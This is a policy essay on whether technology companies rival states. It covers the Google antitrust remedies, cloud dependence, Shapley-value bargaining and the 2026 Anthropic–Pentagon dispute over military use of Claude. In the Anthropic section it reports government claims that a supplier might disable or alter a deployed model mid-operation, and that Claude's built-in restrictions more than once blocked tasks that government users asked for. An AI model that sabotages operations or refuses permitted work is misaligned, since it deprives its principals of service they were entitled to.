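The history of AT&T's equipment business supports the argument that breaking up large companies weakens security, but less clearly than it seems to. AT&T kept the business in the 1984 break-up and chose to separate it in 1996 as Lucent, which took most of Bell Labs with it. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Finland's Nokia bought the combined company ten years later. The United States now has no large manufacturer of mobile network equipment to compete with Huawei. Some policy experts blame the break-up of AT&T, a view Laskai and Foster consider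 credulous.

### Google's security argument in court

Companies have long used national security as a defence in antitrust cases. Pentagon lobbying helped AT&T keep its equipment business in 1956. When the government tried again to break up the company in the early 1980s, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger objected that military command systems relied on its network. President Reagan refused to stop the case. According to Laskai and Foster, the judge heard the Pentagon's concerns and then made the Justice Department address them. The final plan included a single control centre that could run the separated networks after a national catastrophe or nuclear attack. Bateman similarly recommends designing any remedy for unlawful conduct so that it protects national security.

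Some recent appeals to security have been weaker. Apple warned that one of the Senate bills would expose iPhones to state-sponsored attacks by letting users install apps from outside its store. Ellis and Frederick reply that Apple already allows this on its Mac computers, which it advertises as secure.

Google made its own security argument after a federal court ruled in August 2024 that it had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search. The company had paid phone makers and browser developers to make Google the default search engine. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell the Chrome browser and its investments in AI companies. Google met with the department in early 2025 and stressed the company's importance to national security. According to PYMNTS's summary of a Bloomberg report, Google's representatives named no particular threats.

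In March the department dropped its demand that Google sell its AI investments, as Mintz's *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments* (2025) reported, and asked instead for advance notice of such deals. It still wanted Google to sell Chrome. The department said it made the change because of the risk of unintended consequences for the AI industry. Anthropic, which had received money from Google, had also objected to the original demand, so it is hard to know how much Google's security argument contributed.

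In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). He found that Google's dominance owed too much to lawful causes, such as the quality of its search engine, to justify a break-up. The government had not shown that milder measures would fail, and more than 80 percent of Chrome's users were outside the United States. Chrome also relied on Google's systems for sign-in, data storage and cybersecurity. A Google executive had testified that a separated Chrome would become less secure, and the judge doubted that a buyer could avoid making the product substantially worse. This concern was about the safety of Chrome's users, a much narrower matter than national defence. The judge also rejected the notice requirement for AI investments as unrelated to what Google had done wrong.

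The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia followed in December with a six-year order, *Final Judgment* (2025), which bars Google from requiring phone makers to take its search engine, browser or AI products in order to get its other apps. Google must also give qualified competitors some of the data behind its search engine at marginal cost, and supply them with search results under five-year licences. A competitor may use these results for up to 40 percent of its American queries in the first year and a falling share after that. Google must pay for a five-member technical committee that can inspect its source code. The court let Google keep paying for default placement, which cost it more than $26 billion in 2021, but limited those agreements to one year.

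The remedy includes a national security condition on who may receive Google's data. Both sides agreed that a qualified competitor must not pose a risk to the security of the United States, according to a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Google wanted the court to decide which companies met this test, but the judge left the decision to the federal government and the states that had sued. Google did persuade the judge that competitors should requalify every year. As in the AT&T case, security concerns changed the details of the remedy but did not exempt the company from it.

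Google kept Chrome against the Justice Department's wishes by persuading a judge, so it did not sideline the state. ITIF (2025) welcomed the ruling as a setback for the broader campaign to break up large technology companies, and predicted that a break-up of Google's advertising technology business was also unlikely. In September 2026 another federal judge refused to order that break-up and restricted Google's conduct instead, as Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz* reported. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, objected that both judges had left Google with the means to keep suppressing competition. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

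The search case is now on appeal. The government wants to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to overturn the finding that it broke the law. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

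## What evidence would show where power sits

People on every side of this argument can cite the same event. When a judge let Google keep Chrome, those who think technology companies rival the state could see a firm too important to break up, while those who think states prevail could see a firm that needed a court's permission to keep its own browser. Such an event helps decide between the views only if each side has said beforehand which results would count against its view.

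### Five tests

The views differ on five questions: whether a state can replace its supplier, who can switch the service off, who wins open disputes, who shapes policy before a dispute arises, and who knows more about the technology. For each question, the table lists evidence that an outsider, or at least an auditor with access, could observe.

| Question | What to observe | Favours the rival-power view | Favours the view that states prevail | Favours the instrument or merger view |
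|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the state replace the supplier? | Time and cost of moving a working system elsewhere | Years, with vital work stopped meanwhile | Weeks, or a fallback that works | Quick for the home state, slow for foreign customers (instrument) |
| Who can switch the service off? | Who can stop it, who can order that, and who can restart it | The company can, and no government can make it restore the service | The customer can keep the system running alone | The home government can order a shut-off abroad (instrument) |
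| Who wins open disputes? | The government's settled decision, and what then happened | Companies defeat their home governments | Governments win even when winning costs them a service | Only the home government wins (instrument); companies whose leaders hold official posts win and others lose (merger) |
| Who shapes policy beforehand? | Successive drafts and records of meetings | Officials drop plans for fear of losing a service | Plans go through against suppliers' wishes | Executives help write the plans (merger) |
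| Who knows more? | Whether officials can check a supplier's claims without its help | Only the company can say what its system does | Government engineers find faults themselves | The company briefs its home government but not foreign customers (instrument) |

The rows on replacement and switching off show what a company could do to a state. A company that passes both tests might still want what its government wants, so we also need evidence from disputes and drafts to see whether it ever uses its position.

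Spending is a poor guide to how hard a supplier would be to replace. Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics*, argued in 1979 that a country's dependence on imported oil is determined by what it would lose by going without, regardless of what it pays for the oil. Buying sand or caviar creates no dependence, because sand is easy to buy elsewhere and caviar is easy to do without. Stan (2026), in *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk*, reports that 95 percent of British public bodies spent money on the largest American clouds in 2023/24. Of the £17.7 billion that went to major technology suppliers, those cloud companies and their resellers received £9.9 billion. These figures are good evidence of concentration, but they don't show whether the tax office could move to another supplier in a month or in five years.

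To find that out, a government would have to move one working system and record how long it took, what it cost and what stopped in the meantime. Without such trials, the debate relies on the opinions of people with an interest in it. European defence officials put their continent's cloud and AI technology eight to ten years behind America's, according to IO+'s *EU wants to exclude U.S. tech. Defense warns of risks* (2026). Shepherd's *Dependencies that once delivered efficiency* (2026) reports analysts' warnings that giving up foreign technology may not be feasible at all. The officials have reason to be cautious, because they would have to work with whatever replaced the American systems. A ten-year lag also matters much less for a stock ledger than for recognising targets. Airbus is moving some key applications from Amazon's cloud to the French firm Scaleway, and the time that takes will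 be better evidence than either opinion.

More than one party can usually control whether a service runs. An engineer at the cloud company can stop the servers, the company's home government may be able to order the engineer to do so, and the customer may or may not be able to restart them. European public bodies now ask bidders who controls the encryption keys, whether the service can operate independently and how a customer can leave, according to Google Cloud in a Reuters report that the Chinese site ITHome summarised in November 2026. If a ministry holds the keys, the company cannot read its files, but the company can still turn off the servers that store them.

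A direct test is to cut the system off from the company's network and see how long it keeps working. This would be especially useful for mixed arrangements such as S3NS, a joint venture of Google Cloud and the French defence company Thales. S3NS holds a French security certificate and has a place in the European Commission's programme for sovereign cloud services. Its independence from Washington depends partly on how long it could run without Google's updates.

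Disputes are the most direct evidence of where power sits, provided someone records what each side wants before anyone knows the outcome. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic is so far evidence of the state's power, because the department stopped using the company's model instead of accepting its terms. The Crimea episode of 2022 is evidence of SpaceX's power, because Ukraine did not get the Starlink coverage it wanted from the company.

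It also matters whether anyone made a threat that could have worked. Bachrach and Baratz point out that a threat gives power only if its target understands the demand, regards the penalty as a real loss, minds that loss more than giving way, and believes the threat. A president who threatens to campaign against a member of Congress has no power over the member if the member expects the attack to win votes. Similarly, a company's threat to leave a country may fail because the government would be glad to see it go, and that failure would be weak evidence about companies the government needs.

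To see who shapes policy before a dispute arises, a researcher can compare successive drafts of a rule with the dates of the company's meetings and letters. Bosoer argues that dependence gives technology companies an unprecedented capacity to influence policy, and draft histories would show how often they use it. Britain's competition regulator found that Amazon and Microsoft hold entrenched market power in cloud services, but it chose voluntary commitments over binding rules, as Stan reports. If officials had drafted binding rules and dropped them after one of the companies hinted at cancelling an investment, that would support the rival-power view. If the regulator also prefers voluntary commitments in industries the state does not depend on, its general habits are the more likely explanation.

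An auditor can test whether the government or the company understands a system better by planting the same fault in a copy of it, giving it to each side's engineers, and timing both teams. Stan describes the clouds that British public bodies use as systems the government cannot fully see inside, and this test would show how much that matters. But a company can understand a system better than its government customer does and still not know how the customer uses it. Microsoft understood Azure far better than Unit 8200 did, but learned from a newspaper what the unit was storing there.

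### What a second supplier is worth

A government with several possible suppliers can bargain harder than a government with one. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, puts a number on the difference. It is a player's average chance of completing a winning group when players join one at a time and every order is equally likely:

φᵢ = (orders in which player i completes a winning group) / n!,

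where n is the number of players and n! is the number of orders in which they could join. Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, used it to compare the power of different bodies and members in legislatures, including the US Congress.

Suppose a government needs a cloud service that any one of three suppliers can provide. A group wins once it contains the government and at least one supplier. The four players can join in 24 different orders. The government completes the winning group in every order except the six in which it joins first, because it needs only one supplier to have joined before it. Its share is therefore 18/24, or 3/4. A supplier completes the group only when it joins second, right after the government. This happens in two of the 24 orders, so each supplier's share is 1/12.

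With one supplier, there are only two orders in which the government and the supplier can join, and whoever joins second completes the group, so each has a share of 1/2. Adding a second supplier raises the government's share to 2/3 and a third raises it to 3/4, but a tenth would add less than 1/100. Most of the gain comes from the first few added suppliers, which helps governments in industries that will never have ten.

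The government loses the gain from having several suppliers on any point where they all take the same position. If all three refuse to let it use their service for fully autonomous weapons, for example, it cannot threaten to switch to another, so they act as one supplier and the split is again 1/2 and 1/2. Employees or customers could have pushed all three to refuse without any collusion between them. If one supplier then agreed to the use, the government's share would rise to 2/3, and the two still refusing would have 1/6 between them. The three might still compete on price, so in the same contract the government could hold 3/4 of the bargaining power over price and only 1/2 over the permitted uses.

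These numbers leave out a great deal, including switching time and legal compulsion. If switching takes two years, a ministry with two possible replacements for its supplier is hardly better off in the first month than a ministry with none. A supplier has a share because the government needs its consent. If the company's home government can lawfully order it to provide the service, that government doesn't need its consent, and the company's share on that issue falls to zero.

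Secrecy matters too, because the calculation assumes that everyone knows who can supply what. The ministry may not know that two of its three suppliers rent space in the same data centre, and a supplier may not know that the ministry has a classified backup. Shapley and Shubik proposed their method for judging a committee's rules before anyone knows what its members want. It can similarly help compare ways to buy a service, but it cannot predict who will win a particular dispute.

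### Five ways to misread the record

It is easy to overestimate companies' power by studying only dramatic cases. Suppose companies and governments have 200 disputes over ten years and the companies win ten. The press covers all ten, because corporate defiance is news, but only ten of the 190 that governments won. Someone relying on press reports would conclude that companies win half the time, when they win one in twenty. Researchers can avoid this by choosing their sample before looking at the outcomes, for example by taking every contract in which a ministry's supplier objected to some use of its product.

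Bachrach and Baratz warn that a study's premises can determine its findings. A researcher who assumes that everyone involved in a decision has some power will always find that power is widely spread. By that method, a technology company would count as a centre of power just because it was invited to a summit.

Quiet compliance can also look like agreement when a supplier or ministry is giving way out of fear, and that fear may be mistaken. Bachrach and Baratz describe people who grudgingly do what they think someone else wants, then discover that they had misread the other person or that no punishment was coming. Suppose a ministry drops a contract clause because its officials expect the cloud company to walk away, when the company's lawyers would have accepted the clause after a short negotiation. The company has influenced the contract without making a threat or even knowing about the clause.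 The ministry could test its fear by asking for the clause.

Baldwin's main target was the habit of counting resources as influence. Ray Cline, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, had published a formula for the power of nations in 1975:

P = (C + E + M) × (S + W).

Ray Cline's formula for national power adds scores for population and territory, the economy and the military, then multiplies the total by scores for strategy and national will. The Soviet Union scored 67.5 and the United States 35. Baldwin objected that these totals are almost no help in judging which government could get which other government to do what. A resource that helps in one setting may be useless or even harmful in another, as nuclear weapons would be, in Baldwin's example, to a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with them.

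Analysts who count resources are often surprised when the side with more of them loses, and tend to blame its leaders' lack of skill or will. That excuse makes their original estimate impossible to disprove. Baldwin thinks it more likely that the loser had "a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". Anyone who thinks large companies rival states can make the same excuse, by saying after every defeat that the company chose not to use its strength.

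*Digital Sovereigns*, a master's thesis (Bollerman, 2024), makes this mistake when it treats market values larger than countries' GDP as a sign of state-like power. It also cites technology companies' deals for nuclear electricity as evidence that they are as autonomous as city-states. But Bollerman also reports that when Amazon tried to buy more power from a Pennsylvania nuclear plant, other parties challenged the deal and it ended up in a regulatory dispute, which an autonomous city-state would probably not have faced.

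The last mistake is to credit an action to whoever carried it out. In their story of the armed sentry, Bachrach and Baratz add another visitor who wants to die but cannot bring himself to commit suicide. He ignores the order to halt, and the sentry shoots him. Although the sentry fired, the visitor got his way by relying on the sentry's duty to shoot.

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every user worldwide. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the US Commerce Department had ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, and Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*,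 complained that "a foreign government" had switched off the world's most advanced model. That is a fair description of what happened to British users, but the order did not cover American citizens, who lost access because Anthropic could not comply without cutting them off too.

The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Whenever a service is shut off, a researcher can ask whose decision would have had to change to keep it on. In this case it was mainly the Commerce Department's, though Anthropic could in principle have defied the department.

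### A defence ministry on an American cloud

An invented case, with figures meant to be plausible, shows how the tests work together. A mid-sized European defence ministry has a budget of €8 billion a year. Its logistics system, which tracks fuel, ammunition and spare parts, runs on one American company's cloud. The ministry pays €25 million a year for this service, and the data centre is in its own country.

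A planned move to a European supplier would take 24 months and cost €90 million, mostly to rewrite the parts of the system that rely on the American company's own database and login services. That is about 1 percent of one year's defence budget. (For a real figure to set beside it, the European Commission's sovereign cloud contracts of April 2026, which went to four European-led groups, are worth up to €180 million over six years, as ITHome reported.)

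If the service stopped without warning, an emergency effort could replace it in 12 months. Until then, local copies and spreadsheets would handle 40 percent of the work in a crisis. If f is the share of the work that the fallback can do and T is the time to a full replacement, the loss is

L = (1 − f) × T = 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 months

of normal service. For €12 million a year, the ministry could keep a simpler copy of the system on a European company's servers, ready to take over 85 percent of the work after two weeks. The loss would then be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 11.5, or about two months. Without that copy, the American company is fairly easy to replace with two years' notice and very hard to replace during a war. The ministry could call its bluff over next year's price, but not over next week's ammunition.

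The ministry holds its own encryption keys, and its officials assume this keeps them in control. In an exercise, technicians disconnect the data centre from the company's systems in America. Orders already in the system go through, but after eight hours nobody can log in, because the login service has to check with a server abroad. The national police could occupy the building and still not have a working system. The company can therefore switch the service off, and the US government can order it to. After the Anthropic shut-off in June, former French interior minister Bruno Retailleau said that a country in this position "can be unplugged overnight", as quoted by IAPP.

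The record of disputes is thin. The ministry once asked for 12 months of continued service after the end of a contract, the company offered three, and they settled on nine after the ministry invited other bids. The ministry did fairly well in what was ordinary commercial bargaining, but this is weak evidence about who would hold power in a war, when the ministry could not wait for other bids.

An early draft of the ministry's purchasing rules required every critical system to run without a connection to its supplier, but the final version does not. If the minutes show that officials dropped the requirement because the company threatened to withdraw, that supports the rival-power view. If a European bidder had also told them that the requirement would double the price, cost is the more likely reason. In a test with a planted fault, the company's engineers find the cause in three hours, while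 the ministry's need two days. The ministry would therefore have trouble checking the company's explanation if the company blamed an outage on a technical fault.

The ministry is badly exposed in a crisis, but more to the US government than to the company, which has little reason to drop a paying customer on its own. This fits the instrument view better than the rival-power view. The case for the rival-power view would be stronger if the company cut off service against the US government's wishes and the government could not make it reconnect.

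The Shapley value can help the ministry choose a remedy. Suppose the US government can forbid any American company to serve the ministry. A group then wins if it contains the ministry and either a European supplier or both an American supplier and the US government.

| Suppliers available | Ministry's share | US government's share | All suppliers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One American | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
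| Three American | 9/20 | 9/20 | 1/10 |
| One American and one European | 7/12 | 1/12 | 1/3 |

Adding two more American suppliers takes bargaining power away from the companies, but Washington gains as much as the ministry. Adding a single European supplier helps the ministry more and cuts Washington's share to a quarter of what it was. This assumes the European supplier can take over at once, which is roughly true only if the ministry pays for the standby copy.

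It also assumes that Washington cannot pressure the European supplier. The Dutch firm ProcoliX dropped the International Criminal Court for fear of American sanctions. If the ministry's European supplier would do the same, it needs Washington's consent just as an American company does, and the ministry and the US government each have 5/12.

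## Who prevails when a company and its own government disagree

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is unusually good evidence because both sides wrote down what they wanted before either knew how it would end. The government's aim later changed, though, from using Anthropic's model, Claude, without restrictions to getting rid of it altogether.

### An ultimatum over two uses

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. At first the Pentagon did not treat these terms as a danger, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top secret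 clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept two. For three months its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the people who wrote surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do with information about citizens. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

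Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no other vendor had raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security, declaring it a supply chain risk and cutting it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Or he might treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

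Amodei refused on 26 February but accepted that military decisions belong to the department, not private companies. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that nobody who did business with the military could have any commercial dealings with the company. On 3 March he formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

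Bachrach and Baratz would call this force, not power, because Hegseth carried out his threat only after it had failed. He did not get Claude for all lawful uses, and Anthropic did not get a contract on its own terms. The government also never tried the Defense Production Act, which would have directly tested whether it could override Anthropic's refusal. Anthropic refused to sell and lost the customer, but that does not show it could have withstood an order to supply.

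Anthropic had less control in practice than the word "veto" suggests. Lin found that its limits on military use were purely contractual, because the company could neither see how the department used Claude nor stop a forbidden use. Officials could have broken the terms without Anthropic knowing, but not lawfully, and they needed the company's cooperation to get newer models.

### Two laws and two courts

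Hegseth had relied on two laws that define a supply chain risk differently. Anthropic challenged one designation in San Francisco. It challenged the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, because Congress had given that court sole authority over cases under the second law. The D.C. Circuit ruled in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

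| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 for military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Missing steps in the procedure | The government admitted errors, and they harmed Anthropic | Any error was harmless |
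| Reason for the government's action | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Ruling | Against the government, 27 August | For the government by two votes to one, 25 September |

Lin had suspended the measures before her on 26 March. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, she wrote that a department worried about its chain of command "could just stop using Claude", and Michael called the ruling "a disgrace". On 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic could therefore keep its contracts with civilian agencies but not sign new ones with the Pentagon.

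### What the judges disagreed about

The Pentagon's original case rested on a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the company had demanded an "approval role" in operations and that one of its executives had questioned how the military was using Claude. The executive's questions concerned the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

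Much of this did not hold up in the California case. Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it, and the government offered no evidence otherwise. The "approval role" was an offer to let the department call the company to ask for an exception to one of its two limits. Before the department acted, Amodei had also told it that he had no objection to Claude's use in the operation. By August the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

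The appeals court made a better argument, that the department needs new versions of Claude. A copy of Claude on a military server does not change, but it soon falls behind, and Anthropic trains each replacement. The majority wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that built-in restrictions had also stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. In the one such incident that Lin discusses, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

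This argument about operational control is serious, because a supplier that cannot switch off today's model can still shape what next year's model will refuse to do. But every AI developer has this ability, and the government tests each new version of Claude before approving it. Anthropic differed from its competitors mainly by saying openly what it would refuse. Blacklisting the company for that gives the next supplier a reason to keep quiet about its own limits.

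The majority held that the 2018 law covers such a supplier even if its motives are good. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read "manipulate" as meaning to arrange or control something skilfully, with no suggestion of malice. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reasoning that because "manipulate" is listed beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", it must refer to deceptive and subversive acts. She concluded that Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, agrees with her. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to other threats.

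Henderson's argument seems stronger. On the majority's reading, a mapping company whose licence forbids use in targeting would become a supply chain risk as soon as a defence secretary wanted its maps for that purpose. The majority replies that the department has to know its tools will work in battle, whatever the supplier's reasons for limiting them. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker one for barring the department's contractors from using the product in their work for it.

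The courts also differed on procedure. Both laws allow such an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Lin found no evidence in the record that officials had considered any. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and did not have to study every contractor's use of Claude. It also held that the late notice had not harmed Anthropic, since the company later received the department's materials, responded and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

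Lin and the appeals court disagreed most sharply about motive. Lin stressed that nobody in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk until the quarrel reached the press, and that Michael's memorandum complained about Anthropic's public statements. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." An official who feared sabotage is unlikely to have written that. The appeals court accepted that Amodei's advocacy was protected speech but held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term.

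Each explanation fits some of the government's actions better than others. The refusal explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why agencies that regulate housing finance and securities had to stop too. Those wider bans were at issue in the case before Lin but not in the appeal. The two designations are harder to separate, because Hegseth made them together and Michael gave reasons for both in his memorandum.

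The majority thought the final choice belonged to the president and the defence secretary, who "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's position would give the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Those cases show that a reversal is possible, but estimating its likelihood would also require knowing how often the court denied such requests.

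Even if Anthropic won, it would not gain a veto over the military. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier, and her March order did not require it to use Claude. The litigation is about how far the government may punish a company beyond ceasing to buy from it. The designation will not be settled until the litigation ends.

### How much the Pentagon needed Claude

The government banned Claude as it was starting a war in which it used Claude. The campaign against Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. In that campaign, the armed forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for managing military operations, which included Claude. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic had until recently supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Bloomberg's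 source said the military was still using Claude in Iran on the day a defence official called the ban "effective immediately".

The ban therefore came with a long transition. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until the beginning of September, to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems. On 10 September Michael estimated that the move was about 90 percent complete, so the department missed the deadline by at least about a week. The first of the five tests is replacement, and replacing Claude took the Pentagon more than six months.

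That figure is for an orderly move with the old supplier's help. Amodei had offered that help, and Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not provide it. If Anthropic had been able to shut Claude down on 28 February and had done so, the military would have lost it at the start of a war. Nobody has published an estimate of how that would have affected Maven. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Bloomberg that removing Claude would be "painful for all involved".

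The department could break with Anthropic because it had other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban, and in May the department chose eight companies for its classified systems. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, Anthropic was the only model-maker to refuse the "all lawful use" standard. This fits the bargaining model in the previous section, in which a government gains from a second supplier as long as the suppliers do not all object to the same thing. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but neither company joined its refusal. If both had, Hegseth could not have said that he had many other vendors to choose from.

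The new suppliers' terms are less clear than the phrase "all lawful uses" suggests. OpenAI said its deal had stronger safeguards than Anthropic's. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called those safeguards "safety theater", though he later apologised for the memo's tone. The terms matter for judging the government's motives. If OpenAI obtained a right to stop some lawful military use, the department gave it something it had punished Anthropic for requesting. If the safeguards only restate existing law, OpenAI gave the department everything it had asked for.

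The government also remained interested in Anthropic's newest work. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it was offering for cyber defence, and officials from several agencies discussed using it. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos, even though the Defense Department, of which the agency is part, was then arguing in court that it could not trust the company. A government that replaces a supplier's current product may still return to that supplier for a better one.

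### What refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of bans would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm. One partner had already replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its non-military work for the Food and Drug Administration. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the company's claim that the designation had cost it billions. Anthropic had a legal incentive to give large estimates because it needed to show harm.

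The company could evidently bear the loss. It was worth $380 billion when the ban came, and the Associated Press reported that the stock market valued it at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November. Investors might have paid even more without the dispute. A smaller contractor with mostly military customers would have been much less able to bear such a penalty.

Other contractors will have learned from the case too. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being declared a national security threat. Lawyers are already telling contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, although the designation does not cover their civilian business. If suppliers now leave restrictions out of their first drafts, the Pentagon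 will have gained more power from punishing Anthropic than it showed in the original negotiation, but a count of open disputes will miss it.

### Nvidia changes the rule

When the US government tightened its export controls on AI chips, Nvidia stopped the affected sales, took the losses and asked for different rules. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the controls were giving the Chinese market to Huawei, and that the United States would gain more if Chinese developers kept building on American technology.

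Nvidia's first success came in May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would scrap a rule that would have capped sales of advanced chips to most of the world. The announcement came two days before companies had to comply. The Biden administration had issued the rule in its last days, partly to stop the chips reaching China through other countries, and Nvidia had publicly attacked it the same day. Other American technology companies and several foreign governments had also objected.

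The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip shows how hard it is to infer a company's influence from its access to officials. In April 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club where seats cost $1 million. NPR reported on 9 April that the White House had afterwards dropped a plan to restrict the H20. On the same day the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the chip to China. Huang met Trump again in July, and within days Nvidia said officials had promised the licences. Trump later said he had asked for 20 percent of the revenue and Huang had talked him down to 15.

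Huang's lobbying probably contributed to that reversal, but so did negotiations with China. American officials linked the H20 decision to a trade deal under which Beijing would resume exports of rare earth magnets. In Dahl's terms, the chance that Trump would have released the H20 without Huang's lobbying was well above zero, because the trade deal gave him another reason to do so. The argument over percentages is clearer evidence of Huang's influence, if Trump's account is accurate, because only the two of them seem to have been bargaining over the figure.

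Nvidia also wanted to sell China a chip from its newer Blackwell generation. Trump said he would discuss Blackwell with Xi Jinping in October 2025, but afterwards said he had not. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that senior advisers, including Marco Rubio, had talked him out of it. In December Trump instead allowed sales of the H200, an older chip that still has more than six times the H20's computing power by the measure the export rules use. Nvidia could therefore sell China a much more powerful chip than it had been allowed to in the summer, but not the Blackwell chip it wanted to sell.

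The dispute over a provision in the annual defence bill comes closest to agenda-setting. In October 2025 the Senate passed a version of the bill that would have made chip companies offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia campaigned against the provision, while Amazon and Microsoft, which buy enormous numbers of its chips, supported it. The final bill in December left the provision out. Comparing drafts can reveal this kind of change, but the omission does not show that Nvidia was decisive, because the White House's own AI adviser also opposed the provision. Supporters recovered part of the idea a month later, when the January 2026 rule on H200 exports required sellers to certify that American buyers had enough supply and capped sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States.

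The concessions Nvidia won by lobbying the US government brought it very little revenue in the short run, largely because the Chinese government discouraged customers from buying the chips.

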